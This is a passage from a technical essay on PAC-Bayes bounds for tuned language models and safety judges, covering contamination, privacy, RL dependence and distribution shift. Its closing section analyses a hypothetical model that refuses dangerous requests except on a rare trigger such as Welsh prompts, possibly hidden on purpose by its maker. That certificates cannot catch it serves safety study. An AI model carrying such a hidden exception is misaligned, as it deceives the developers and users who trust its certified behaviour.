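PAC-Bayes has its largest advantages over held-out sets that are too small to rely on, since 1% of Egida is eight examples. If 10% were held out, or 79 examples, and the judge mislabelled 10% of those, the upper limit on its error rate would be 20%. PAC-Bayes would give a tighter limit only if training on the other 713 examples, instead of all 792, made the judge much worse.

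Another of their experiments suggests that holding out a tenth of the data does little harm. For the 1-billion-weight Llama Guard, they chose among nine LoRA-GT settings in two ways. In the first, they trained on all the data and took the setting with the tightest certificate. In the second, they trained on 90% and took the setting with the lowest error on the remaining 10%. The average test error over the four datasets was 21.7% with the first method and 20.9% with the second. On Egida, choosing by certificate gave the shortest adaptor, with a test error of 20.4%, while choosing by validation gave a longer one with 16.8%.

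Lamb and colleagues also point out that a held-out bound gives the same limit for two judges with equal error, however much tuning changed them. That matters for a theory of generalization, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a judge would usually do better with the held-out test.

### From judging text to writing it

Another recent method has also been applied only to classifiers. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use algorithmic stability, as Li and colleagues did for RLHF. They compute the stability with software, rather than deriving it by hand, by tracking all the weights that training could reach if one training example were swapped. An additional inequality extends the result from the observed dataset to other datasets from the same source. With one natural choice of settings and 95% confidence, this extension multiplies the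 bound by about 3.9.

The method is applied to classification heads, small output layers that developers train on top of a language model. The method needs no prior or KL divergence, so its bound does not include the distance from the starting model. It bounds the expected generalization gap over all the datasets that might have been drawn, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate covers the particular model that training produced.

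As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a numerical PAC-Bayes bound on the behaviour of an assistant that writes answers, as opposed to a judge that labels them, after tuning by RLHF or directly on preference data. Tang and colleagues proved a theorem for RLHF but did not evaluate it numerically, and the bounds for LLaMA2-Chat concern its prediction of web text. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they score whether answers are correct, not whether behaviour is safe.

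The same method would work for safety tuning given a suitable score. The theorem applies to any bounded score that a fixed rule assigns to a prompt and a response. Safety is harder to check automatically than whether code passes unit tests, but a fixed judge could assign the score. The bound would then limit how often the assistant writes something the judge flags.

A judge's certificate could in principle close the remaining gap. An unsafe response either gets flagged or shows that the judge is wrong, so

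P(unsafe) ≤ P(judge flags the response) + P(judge is wrong)

Suppose one certificate bounds the share of flagged responses at 2% and another bounds the judge's error at 17%, each with 95% confidence. Together they bound the share of unsafe responses at 19% with 90% confidence, and 17 of those 19 percentage points come from the judge's error. The judge's certificate would have to be based on labelled responses from the same assistant, since a certificate for judging Alpaca-7B does not apply.

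The weakness is worse when unsafe text is rare. If 1% of an assistant's responses are unsafe, a judge that labels everything "safe" is wrong only 1% of the time but catches none of them. A 17% limit on overall error cannot rule out such a judge. To show that the judge works as a filter, a certificate would have to bound the share of unsafe responses it misses, which requires a large sample of unsafe responses.

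### Tuning with 13 numbers

A useful bound for a writing assistant would also require the tuned behaviour to fit in a very small file. Zhu and colleagues' adaptors took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is small enough for a useful bound with half a million training problems but not with 10,000. Work by Morris and colleagues suggests that some behaviours need far fewer bits.

They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a tuned model, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems. They rewarded right answers and used no KL penalty. All layers shared the same 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, so the whole change took 26 bytes. Accuracy on validation problems rose from 76% to 91%. For comparison, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trained numbers in the smallest ordinary LoRA adaptor for Qwen2.5-7B. At 16 bits each, that is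 more than 5,000 bits for every problem in GSM8K.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 88.2% before tuning, taken from other researchers, and 91.8% after tuning 13 numbers. The gain from tuning those 26 bytes could therefore be 15 points or less than 4.

Morris and colleagues did not compute a bound, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The 26 bytes are 208 bits, or 222 bits (154 nats) with a length code. If the tuned model also gets 9% of the training problems wrong, the formula from the worked certificate limits its error on fresh problems to 16%, at 95% confidence. A few dozen extra bits for the learning rate and other settings would raise that limit by less than one percentage point.

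So the guaranteed accuracy is about 84%, provided that the training problems were not already in the pretraining data. This is well above one of the two accuracy figures for the untrained model but below the other, so even this very tight guarantee might not be evidence that tuning helped.

The same calculation shows how much the bound weakens as the file gets longer. With 120 trained parameters, the model reached 95% accuracy, but the bound would guarantee only about 72%. Coarser rounding could recover some of the difference.

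Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size. With 13 trained numbers it reached 83%, which gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 74%, and it needed adaptors 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, which is relevant to the task, while a written demonstration carries many more bits, most of them about wording, with nothing to indicate which are relevant.

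If they are right, behaviour taught through demonstrations will be harder to certify than behaviour taught through rewards. Lamb and colleagues trained their judges by supervised fine-tuning, yet very short adaptors were enough, probably because the text to imitate was a single label.

Suppose 26 bytes were also enough to teach an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and it refused all 31,000 requests used in tuning (the number of prompts used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning). The bound would certify a failure rate of at most about one in 190. If the assistant also refused every one of 31,000 fresh requests, a held-out bound would certify a rate of at most about one in 10,000.

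No experiment has shown that 26 bytes is enough for safety tuning. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the Llama models they tried needed about ten times as many trained numbers as the Qwen models. They suspect that the knowledge was already in the network and that training mostly changed the style, for instance by making answers longer. Refusing may be a similarly simple change for a model that already recognizes dangerous requests. But a useful assistant also has to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, and learning to distinguish these from dangerous ones could take many more bits.

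## Which assumptions of the bound does real tuning break?

The 84% guarantee for the model tuned with 13 parameters on GSM8K holds only if that model had not already seen the problems. Real tuning often violates this condition and others like it, though some of these violations are easy to fix.

### Base models that have seen the tuning data

The theorem allows a prior centred on a base model trained on many other mathematics problems, but not on a base model trained on the tuning problems.

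Suppose a base model solves 60% of fresh problems. Its pretraining data included half of the 10,000 problems in the tuning sample, and it has memorized their answers, so it gets 80% of the sample right. Before any tuning, Q = P and the parameter KL is zero. McAllester's formula then gives an upper bound of 22% on the error on fresh problems, but the true error is 40%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs of such memorization in the Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any exactly.

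MATH-500 is a test set, so this does not prove that any tuning sample leaked. But GSM8K is just as public, and the model tuned with 13 numbers belongs to the Qwen2.5 family.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, and its score on MATH-500 still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady gain. The KL divergence between the model before and after training was also lower on MATH-500 than on the new problems. The large improvement from a small change in the model was a symptom of memorization here, even though it looks like a good sign under the argument from closeness.

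Deleting exact copies of benchmark problems from the pretraining data does not remove semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for such duplicates. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

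To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Exact copies of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half and 9 points on the other half. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns fresh problems from the same source, so by that standard 9 of the 17 points are real improvement and only the remaining 8 are misleading. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, both halves gained about 20 points, so almost none of the gain was misleading. The copies were added during fine-tuning, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of copies in pretraining data.

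Developers can also make the prior depend on the sample by choosing a base model for its score on the same problems. They can fix this by listing the candidate base models in advance and applying a union bound, which adds only 4.6 nats for a hundred candidates. The union bound doesn't help if a candidate has memorized the sample.

### Fresh data and private priors

The simplest repair for a contaminated prior is to compute the bound only on examples that did not influence the prior. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues point out in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) that training can still use all the data, as long as the empirical risk and the sample size n in the bound exclude the examples that shaped the prior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) credits the technique to Seeger and notes that developers may use any method to learn the prior from the first part of the data.

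For a language model, the natural way to split the data is by date, computing the certificate only on prompts that people wrote after pretraining ended. If only 2,000 of 10,000 prompts are recent enough, a parameter KL of 100 nats adds 0.16 to McAllester's bound, compared with 0.07 if all 10,000 could be used.

Sometimes building the prior from part of the data makes the bound tighter. In an example from Dziugaite and colleagues, a simple classifier learns from 100 points with steps that shrink over time, so noise in the early points has a large effect on the final weights. Even the best prior that ignores the sample gives a vacuous bound, but a prior built from the first 24 points gives a bound of about 15%. They also computed a bound for networks that recognize handwritten digits. With a posterior centred on the weights that ordinary training finds, it was 11%, compared with 46% for the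 best earlier bound.

The other repair lets the prior see the whole sample, provided that no single example has much influence on it. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, use the standard definition of such a limit. A training method is ε-differentially private if swapping one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With a prior chosen by such a method, Seeger's bound becomes

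kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε · √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )

The term ε²/2 does not shrink with more data. For a model that makes no errors on 10,000 examples and has a parameter KL of 100 nats, the 95% confidence bound on its error is 1.7% when ε = 0.1 but 41% when ε = 1. Dziugaite and Roy say that the best ε is often much less than one and can be hard to achieve.

Private pretraining is far from that level. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google pretrained with ε of at most 2. The model performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On the trivia test TriviaQA it scores 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. With ε = 2, the limit in the example above would be 87%. Even that overstates the guarantee, because the theorem requires the strict form of privacy, and VaultGemma has a weaker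 form that allows a tiny probability of failure. VaultGemma's guarantee also counts repeated passages as separate examples, so a problem that appears several times gets less protection. For now, fresh prompts are the only practical repair for a language model.

### Data that the model generates itself

The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses it learns from, and each update changes the responses in the next round. Steps within an episode also depend on each other. For example, a mistake in the third turn of a conversation affects the fourth.

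This matters less than it may seem for single questions, because a bound does not depend on how training produced the final model. If developers drew the prompts independently, they can score the final model's answers and apply the ordinary theorem, as Zhu and colleagues did. The difficulty arises when the prompts depend on the model, for example if a training program keeps picking problems that are currently hard for the model.

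Martingale bounds allow this kind of dependence. They work like the token-level bounds for pretrained models, with rounds of training in place of tokens. Let D_i be a model's expected loss in round i, given the earlier rounds, minus its actual loss in that round. Given the earlier rounds, D_i again averages zero. Since the loss has a range of at most 1, the average of exp(s · D_i) is at most exp(s²/8). Multiplying over n rounds shows that the average of exp(s · (D_1 + … + D_n)) is at most exp(ns²/8), the same limit as for independent examples. Setting s = λ/n and following the rest of the proof gives Catoni's first bound, with the same terms added to the empirical risk.

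The bound applies to the average expected loss over the rounds that took place. If training moved from easy problems to hard ones, the bound covers that mixture of problems and gives no guarantee for the next round.

The formula also requires the loss of every candidate model in every round, but the data contain only the behaviour of the model used in that round. The usual solution is to weight each episode by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the model that produced it. These weights can be very large. If a candidate makes each of an episode's 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the episode's weight is about 21,000.

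Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, argue that reinforcement learning does not naturally produce martingales, and that its data have the structure of a Markov chain instead. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current state and not on how the chain got there. Their bound uses the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the chain's starting point no longer matters. With the loss defined as the negative of the total reward, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

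R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [ r²(1 − γ^(2H)) / ( T(1 − γ²) ) ] · τ · ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(√2/δ) ) )

- T is the number of episodes, and H is the number of steps in each.
- r is the largest possible reward for one step.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- τ is the mixing time, multiplied by a constant.

The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Paulin's inequality for Markov chains. The proof limits how much changing one step can alter the measured average, and uses τ to account for dependence between steps. That limit is doubtful when the episodes come from a different model, because changing the last action changes the weight on the whole episode. Zitouni and colleagues assume that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and r, but this assumption alone does not give such a tight limit on the effect of one step.

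The amount of data the new bound requires grows as 1/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for earlier bounds. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 100 million.

Zitouni and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots, each controlled by a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Every 20,000 steps, their algorithm collected fresh episodes, adjusted the posterior to improve the bound and computed a 90% certificate. The algorithm performed about as well as the standard one it was based on, and the certificates tightened during training. A run of a million steps produces about 50 certificates, so at the 90% level up to five could be false on average.

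The true mixing time is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from how quickly rewards stop being correlated. If the estimate is too low, the certificate is tighter than is justified. For one robot, the researchers instead fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000. Higher values loosened the certificates, but the researchers considered even the loosest ones meaningful.

Because episodes are independent of each other, one can also treat each as a single example and use McAllester's bound, which is simpler and often does as well as the mixing-time bound. Suppose there are 100 episodes of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step, a parameter KL of 10 nats and 90% confidence. The largest possible discounted total reward is about 99. The mixing-time bound subtracts 2.5 from the measured reward if the mixing time τ is 1, 25 if τ is 100 and 80 if τ is 1,000. McAllester's bound subtracts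 27 whatever the mixing time is, so it is better once τ exceeds about 120.

Treating whole episodes as examples is also the better choice for chatbots. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so two conversations that began differently never reach the same state, and the mixing time is as long as the conversation. However, this choice makes the sample much smaller, as in the document-level bounds for pretrained models.

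### Certified models and deployed models

A certificate covers only one posterior, which in the Gaussian case is a network with noisy weights. Developers could reduce the noise until it hardly affects the output, but halving σ quadruples the parameter KL for the same change in the weights.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues report that most attempts to obtain non-vacuous bounds this way fail once the noise is removed. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) derives the exact term to add to the bound when moving from the noisy classifier to the single classifier at its centre. The resulting bound is useful only if that term is small.

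Certificates based on file size avoid the noise, but they apply to a compressed version of the model. Developers can deploy that version and accept its lower accuracy, or use Bazinet and colleagues' method to certify the original.

Changes after certification create the same problem. If the company later rounds the weights to save memory or samples at a different temperature, it is using a model that the certificate does not cover. Even identical weights can behave differently when run by different programs. Lambert says one cause of instability in training agents is a mismatch between the software used for training and the software that generates responses.

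This is easy to fix when the certificate is based on a file. The theorem holds for all models at once, so developers can use the sample to test the version they will serve, and add the serving settings to its description. With 10,000 examples and a parameter KL of 100 nats, recording which of a thousand possible settings is used loosens McAllester's bound by only 0.002.

### Penalties that developers estimate, reset or drop

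A large parameter KL weakens the bound but does not make it false. The argument that closeness guarantees generalization depends on this KL being small, and current practice does little to ensure that.

Even the original RLHF penalty did not cap the output KL. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for it and adjusted β during training. According to Lambert's lecture, each update raised β if the measured KL was above the target and lowered it if it was below, by at most 2%, so doubling β took at least 35 updates. The measured KL was also an estimate, and clipping the log-ratios introduces the additional error in Tang and colleagues' bound.

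Later developers used a small fixed β or none at all. Lambert shows a public run in which OLMo-2-7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, its reward climbed while the output KL rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this a healthy run. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5 also dropped the penalty, and GLM-5's developers did so "to accelerate RL improvement".

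These examples are not a survey. They come mostly from training with checkable answers or tools, where Lambert says over-optimization is less of a danger than with a reward model. They do not show that developers have stopped using the penalty when tuning on human preferences.

Some newer methods limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch of responses. They ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. This keeps each step small but does not limit the total distance from the base model.

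Resetting the reference model between stages has a similar effect. If each stage reaches its ideal solution, the first ends at π₀ · exp(r/β), up to rescaling. A second stage that uses this result as its reference, with the same reward and β, ends at π₀ · exp(2r/β). Three such stages therefore match a single stage with a third of the penalty. Parameter KL can grow even faster. By the squared-distance formula, ten steps of 10 nats each in the same direction put the model 1,000 nats from the start.

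A bound can still hold after developers reset the prior if they compute it on fresh data. The algorithm in the robot experiments did this by regularly moving the prior towards the current posterior and then collecting new episodes. But the KL term then measures the distance from a recent version of the model, so it can be small even when the model is far from where it started.

A useful bound is still possible without the penalty, as Zhu and colleagues showed with tiny adaptors. But developers who tune all the weights with β = 0 have neither a penalty nor a short description to keep the model close to the pretrained one.

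### An easy problem with no useful bound

Even when every assumption holds, a PAC-Bayes bound can be useless for a problem that is easy to learn. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves this for thresholds on a line. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to n. Every number up to some unknown k is labelled "−", and every number above k is labelled "+". A learner can put its threshold anywhere between the highest "−" and the lowest "+" in the sample. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large n is.

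Livni and Moran show that for any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number N, there is a distribution of examples, all correctly labelled by some threshold, for which at least one sample in 16 leads to a parameter KL above N or an error above 25%. This is true for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

A good learner must switch from "−" to "+" somewhere, and where it switches depends on which numbers are in the sample. The prior has to spread its weight over all the places where the switch might fall, so a longer line leaves less weight for each. For the simple algorithm Livni and Moran use as an illustration, the KL grows at least roughly as ln(n)/m² with m examples. To cover all algorithms, they use Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to find a large set of numbers on which a given algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order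 of the examples.

The result has two limits. First, the hard distribution depends on the algorithm, so someone who knows the input distribution can avoid the problem by choosing from a short list of thresholds that approximates all the others. Second, for 50 examples, the line's length n must be so large that taking its logarithm 50 times in a row still leaves a huge number. Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on n perhaps their biggest caveat.

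The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) also raised concerns that the paper used a relatively loose bound and a one-dimensional problem of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and that their result applies to any model class containing the thresholds.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a vacuous bound for a particular language model, and several bounds computed so far are useful. But it does show that a learner can generalize well without staying close to any prior.

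*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) avoids the limit, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* describes this as solving the problem. The method adds an imaginary second "ghost" sample of the same size and lets the prior depend on both samples together, as long as it does not depend on which examples were used for training. Suppose a learner always puts its threshold at the highest "−" in its sample. With 50 training examples and 50 ghost examples, that threshold is at one of 100 points or below all of them. A prior that gives these 101 options equal weight has a KL of 4.6 nats, however long the line is. But this prior is built from the training examples, so a small KL no longer means that the learner stayed close to a model that existed before training.

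## What does the bound say about prompts unlike the tuning prompts?

Suppose a developer tunes an assistant on 10,000 English requests and uses McAllester's formula to compute a valid bound from them. The formula doesn't depend on later prompts, so if the next users write in Welsh, the bound is the same whether the assistant refuses every dangerous Welsh request or complies with every one. To cover Welsh prompts, a bound needs an extra term that compares them with the tuning prompts.

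### A bound with two gaps

The simplest such term is the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, add it to a PAC-Bayes bound for supervised fine-tuning. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

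R_use(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + C · √( ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) · ln n + 8 ) / (2n − 1) ) + C · TV(use, tuning)

R_use is the average loss in use. An example is a prompt with its reference response. The loss must lie between 0 and C. For a yes-or-no score, such as whether the assistant complied, C is 1. The term with the square root limits the in-distribution generalization gap, which is the difference in average loss between the sample and the source it came from. The last term limits the extrapolation gap, which is the difference in average loss between that source and use.

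The proof joins two inequalities. One is a version of McAllester's bound with looser constants than Maurer's. The other compares the two sources for a fixed model h. If an example z has probability p(z) in use and q(z) in tuning, then

R_use(h) − R_tune(h) = Σ loss(z) · ( p(z) − q(z) ) ≤ C · Σ_{p>q} ( p(z) − q(z) ) = C · TV(use, tuning)

The inequality follows from dropping the examples that are rarer in use than in tuning, since they contribute at most zero, and setting the loss on the others to its maximum. Averaging over models drawn from Q gives the same limit for the posterior.

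Closeness to the base model affects only the first gap. Without any tuning, the parameter KL is zero, but the bound still includes the whole TV term. More tuning data from the same source does not shrink that term either.

For example, suppose requests for medical advice make up 0.1% of the tuning examples and 10% of the examples in use, with the relative proportions of everything else unchanged. The TV is 0.100 − 0.001 = 0.099. With 10,000 examples, a parameter KL of 100 nats and 95% confidence, the first gap is at most 0.082. A model that made no errors in tuning might therefore fail on 18% of prompts in use. The shift term can't be made smaller without more information about the model, because a model that fails on every medical request and nothing else has an error rate of 0.1% in tuning and 10% in use, a difference of exactly 0.099.

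Liu and colleagues also state the bound with a KL divergence between the two sources of data. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). In the medical example,

KL(use ‖ tuning) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.461 − 0.094 = 0.367 nats

so the shift term becomes 0.43, more than four times the TV. If the tuning data contained no medical requests, the TV would be 0.10 but this KL would be infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the TV version as the main result and reserve the KL version for moderate shifts. Swapping the two sources inside the KL keeps it finite, because TV is the same in both directions, but the term is still 0.23. If everything in use is of a kind absent from tuning, the TV is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

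### Experiments on data difficulty

Liu and colleagues used the bound to interpret experiments on how difficult tuning data should be. They measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its reference solution. They split three datasets into easy, medium and hard thirds and tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on each third. With one mathematics dataset, the medium third gave the best test accuracy, 68%, compared with 61% for the easy third and 62% for the hard third. With a larger mathematics dataset, the easy third was best. With science questions, the hard third gave 41% and the other two about 53%.

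The amount of data explained much of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues varied it from 1,000 to 128,000 examples at each of seven levels of difficulty. For a fixed amount of data, accuracy was highest at an intermediate difficulty, and that difficulty rose as the amount of data grew. Dropping the longest tenth of the solutions helped with small datasets but hurt with large ones.

A second set of experiments used artificial arithmetic problems, with difficulty set by the number of operations. The starting model had already been trained on problems with 2 to 8 operations. Liu and colleagues tuned it on problems of a single level, such as 6, 10 or 14 operations, and tested it on every level from 2 to 20. Tuning on relatively easy problems improved the model on easy problems and made it worse on hard ones. Tuning on a small number of very hard problems made it worse at every level, although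 the training loss had converged.

In their interpretation, harder data move the model further from its starting point, which increases the first distance in the bound, but also bring the tuning data closer to the test data, which reduces the second. They call this use of the bound "interpretive" because the theorem does not imply that harder data raise the parameter KL. The experiments measure accuracy but neither of the two distances.

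The explanation of the second gap does not work if TV is taken literally. The test contains 19 levels in equal numbers, so tuning on any one of them leaves a TV of at least 18/19, or about 0.95. This minimum is the same for tuning on 6, 10 or 14 operations, but the three tuned models performed differently on the harder problems. TV counts two examples as either identical or different, so it does not reflect that a problem with 12 operations resembles one with 10 more than one with 6. The bound therefore does not measure anything the models carried over from one level to another.

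### Distances that depend on the models

Another problem with TV is that nobody can estimate it reliably from samples. Two samples of 10,000 prompts from the same source might share hardly any identical prompts, so comparing them directly would put the distance near 1. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) replaces TV with a distance that counts only the differences a given class of models can respond to.

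Their theorem is about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a prompt. The disagreement between two models is the share of prompts on which they decide differently. Let D be the largest change in disagreement between tuning and use, over all pairs of models in the class. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of the "HΔH-divergence".) Then every model h in the class satisfies

R_use(h) ≤ R_tune(h) + D + λ

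where λ is the sum of the error rates in tuning and in use for the model h* that makes this sum smallest. To prove it, note that whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree:

R_use(h) ≤ R_use(h*) + disagreement in use ≤ R_use(h*) + disagreement in tuning + D

On tuning prompts, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most R_tune(h) + R_tune(h*). Substituting this gives the theorem.

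Estimating the distance D requires prompts from both sources but no correct answers. One trains a classifier to tell tuning prompts from prompts in use. If the best classifier is right half the time, D is about 0. If it misclassifies 5% of the prompts from each source, D is about 0.9.

For large networks, D is usually too big to be useful. Telling Welsh from English is easy, so a flexible class contains two models that agree on every English prompt and disagree on every Welsh one, which makes D equal 1. The theorem also adds an estimation error that depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. With a VC dimension of a million and a million prompts from each source, that error alone exceeds 20.

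Closeness, in the sense of a short adaptor, might reduce the shift term as well as the first gap. At most 2^80 adaptors fit in ten bytes, and perhaps no two of them behave alike in English but very differently in Welsh. If so, D for this small class would be well below 1. A union bound over all pairs shows that a million prompts from each source would be enough to estimate every disagreement to within a percentage point, but checking 2^160 pairs one by one would take too much computing time.

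It would not remove λ, which nobody can calculate without correct answers for the prompts in use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a term like λ throughout the field's main bounds and describes theorems showing that neither D nor λ can be left out. In one example, tuning prompts and prompts in use alternate along a line. The right answer is "comply" for every tuning prompt and "refuse" for every prompt in use. Each model is a threshold, which gives one answer up to some point on the line and the other answer after it. D is small because the two kinds of prompt are evenly mixed. A threshold can be perfect on either kind alone, but the one that is perfect in tuning is wrong on every prompt in use, and λ is close to 1.

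Another theorem in the survey shows that more tuning data cannot make up for having no prompts from the new source. Suppose three prompts lie in a row and are equally common in tuning, and the model should refuse the two at the ends and comply with the one in the middle. A model that can draw only one dividing line gets at most two of them right. In use, only the middle prompt and one of the end prompts occur. Someone who knew which end prompt it was could choose a model that gets both right. Without knowing this, a learner may fit the wrong end prompt and fail half the time, however many tuning examples it has. A very short adaptor may force a similar choice, since it limits which combinations of behaviours the model can learn.

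### PAC-Bayes bounds for a new source

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, use the average disagreement between models drawn from the posterior, which is never larger than the worst case over all pairs. Draw two models independently from Q. Let d be the probability that they disagree on an example, and e the probability that both are wrong. On a yes-or-no task, if exactly one is wrong then they disagree, so the average error rate is d/2 + e. This leads to

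R_use(Q) ≤ R_tune(Q) + ½ · |d_use − d_tune| + |e_use − e_tune|

Unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate the disagreements, but estimating e_use requires correct answers to prompts from the new source. Germain and colleagues say that in practice they assume the bound's last term is small and ignore it.

The bound depends entirely on that assumption when the posterior is a single model, as in the certificates based on file size. Any two draws are then the same model, so d is zero and e is the error rate. The theorem reduces to R_use ≤ R_tune + |R_use − R_tune|, which is true of any two numbers. Noisy copies of a network have the same problem if they all refuse in English and all comply in Welsh. They never disagree within either language, so measuring disagreement on the unlabelled prompts doesn't reveal the change in behaviour.

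Germain and colleagues' second theorem multiplies the error in tuning instead of adding a distance to it. For a single model, one version is

R_use(h) ≤ β · R_tune(h) + η

Here β is the largest ratio between an example's probability in use and its probability in tuning, and η is at most the share of examples in use that never occur in tuning. In another version, β becomes the coverage factor in Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF. In the medical example β is 100, so a model that fails on 0.01% of examples from the tuning source would fail on at most 1% in use, compared with 10% under the TV bound.

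But the developer would first have to certify the 0.01% rate, which takes about 1.1 million examples using Seeger's form, with a parameter KL of 100 nats and no errors on the sample. With 10,000 examples, the developer can certify only 1.1%, and multiplying that by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which is vacuous. If the tuning source contains no medical requests, η can be as large as 0.10, and no amount of tuning data reduces it.

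*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most assumptions in this field cannot be tested in practice. The dependable remedy is to collect correct answers for prompts from the new source. For the safety judges that Lamb and colleagues certified, a new certificate for the same adaptor takes one pass over a newly labelled sample. The source can include jailbreak attempts as long as the mixture of prompts stays the same after certification, but real attackers are likely to change it.

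### Groups hidden in an average

Even without a shift, the bound gives only a weak limit on errors within a group of prompts. If a group makes up a share α of all prompts, its failures contribute α · R_group to the population risk, so

R_group ≤ R / α

Under Lamb and colleagues' tightest certificate, 16.9%, a judge could therefore mislabel every example in a group that makes up that share of the data. For a group that makes up half the data, the certificate limits the error rate to 34%. For a group that makes up 5%, it gives no limit. This matters after a shift because, as in the medical example, a failure too rare to affect the average in tuning can become a tenth of all traffic.

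Developers who can list the groups in advance can compute a separate bound for each. Suppose they divide the 300,567 BeaverTails examples into 100 equal groups, and an 80-bit judge mislabels 16% of the examples in each. The bound on the judge's overall error is about 17%, and the bound on its error in each group is about 25%, with 95% confidence that all 100 group bounds hold at once. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only groups that the developers thought of and that appear in the data.

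### Two models with almost the same bound

Suppose developers have two tuned models to choose from. Model A refuses dangerous requests. Model B also refuses them, unless the prompt has some rare feature, such as being in Welsh. It then responds exactly as the base model would. The tuning sample contains no Welsh prompts.

A and B respond identically to every tuning prompt, so they have the same empirical risk, reward and measured output KL. In a certificate based on file size, they differ only in how many bits it takes to describe them. Suppose the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, enough to pick out one feature from a list of about a million. In prompt selection, the exception might be four extra words, "unless written in Welsh", if each word adds 3.5 nats under the prior.

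Twenty bits are 13.9 nats, which add 0.0014 nats per example to the complexity term when there are 10,000 examples. If A has a parameter KL of 100 nats and neither model makes an error on the sample, Seeger's form limits the error rate to 1.1% for A and 1.2% for B. If both make errors on 10% of the sample, the limits are 15.0% and 15.3%. However, A refuses every dangerous request in Welsh, while B refuses them only as often as the base model did.

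Both bounds are true, and B performs well on average on prompts from the tuning source, even if that source contains a little Welsh. If one prompt in 10,000 is in Welsh, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the exception adds at most 0.01 percentage points to B's population risk. Neither a sharper inequality nor an added TV term would separate the two models, because their true error rates on the tuning source are almost equal and the TV term, which depends only on the data, is the same for both. The theorem also applies to a model whose maker hid the exception on purpose.

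A has the lower parameter KL because its description is 20 bits shorter, but B has the lower output KL over all prompts because, unlike A, it responds to Welsh prompts exactly as the base model does. An output-KL penalty measured only on the tuning prompts doesn't favour A, and one that also covered Welsh prompts would favour B.

### Do simpler rules win?

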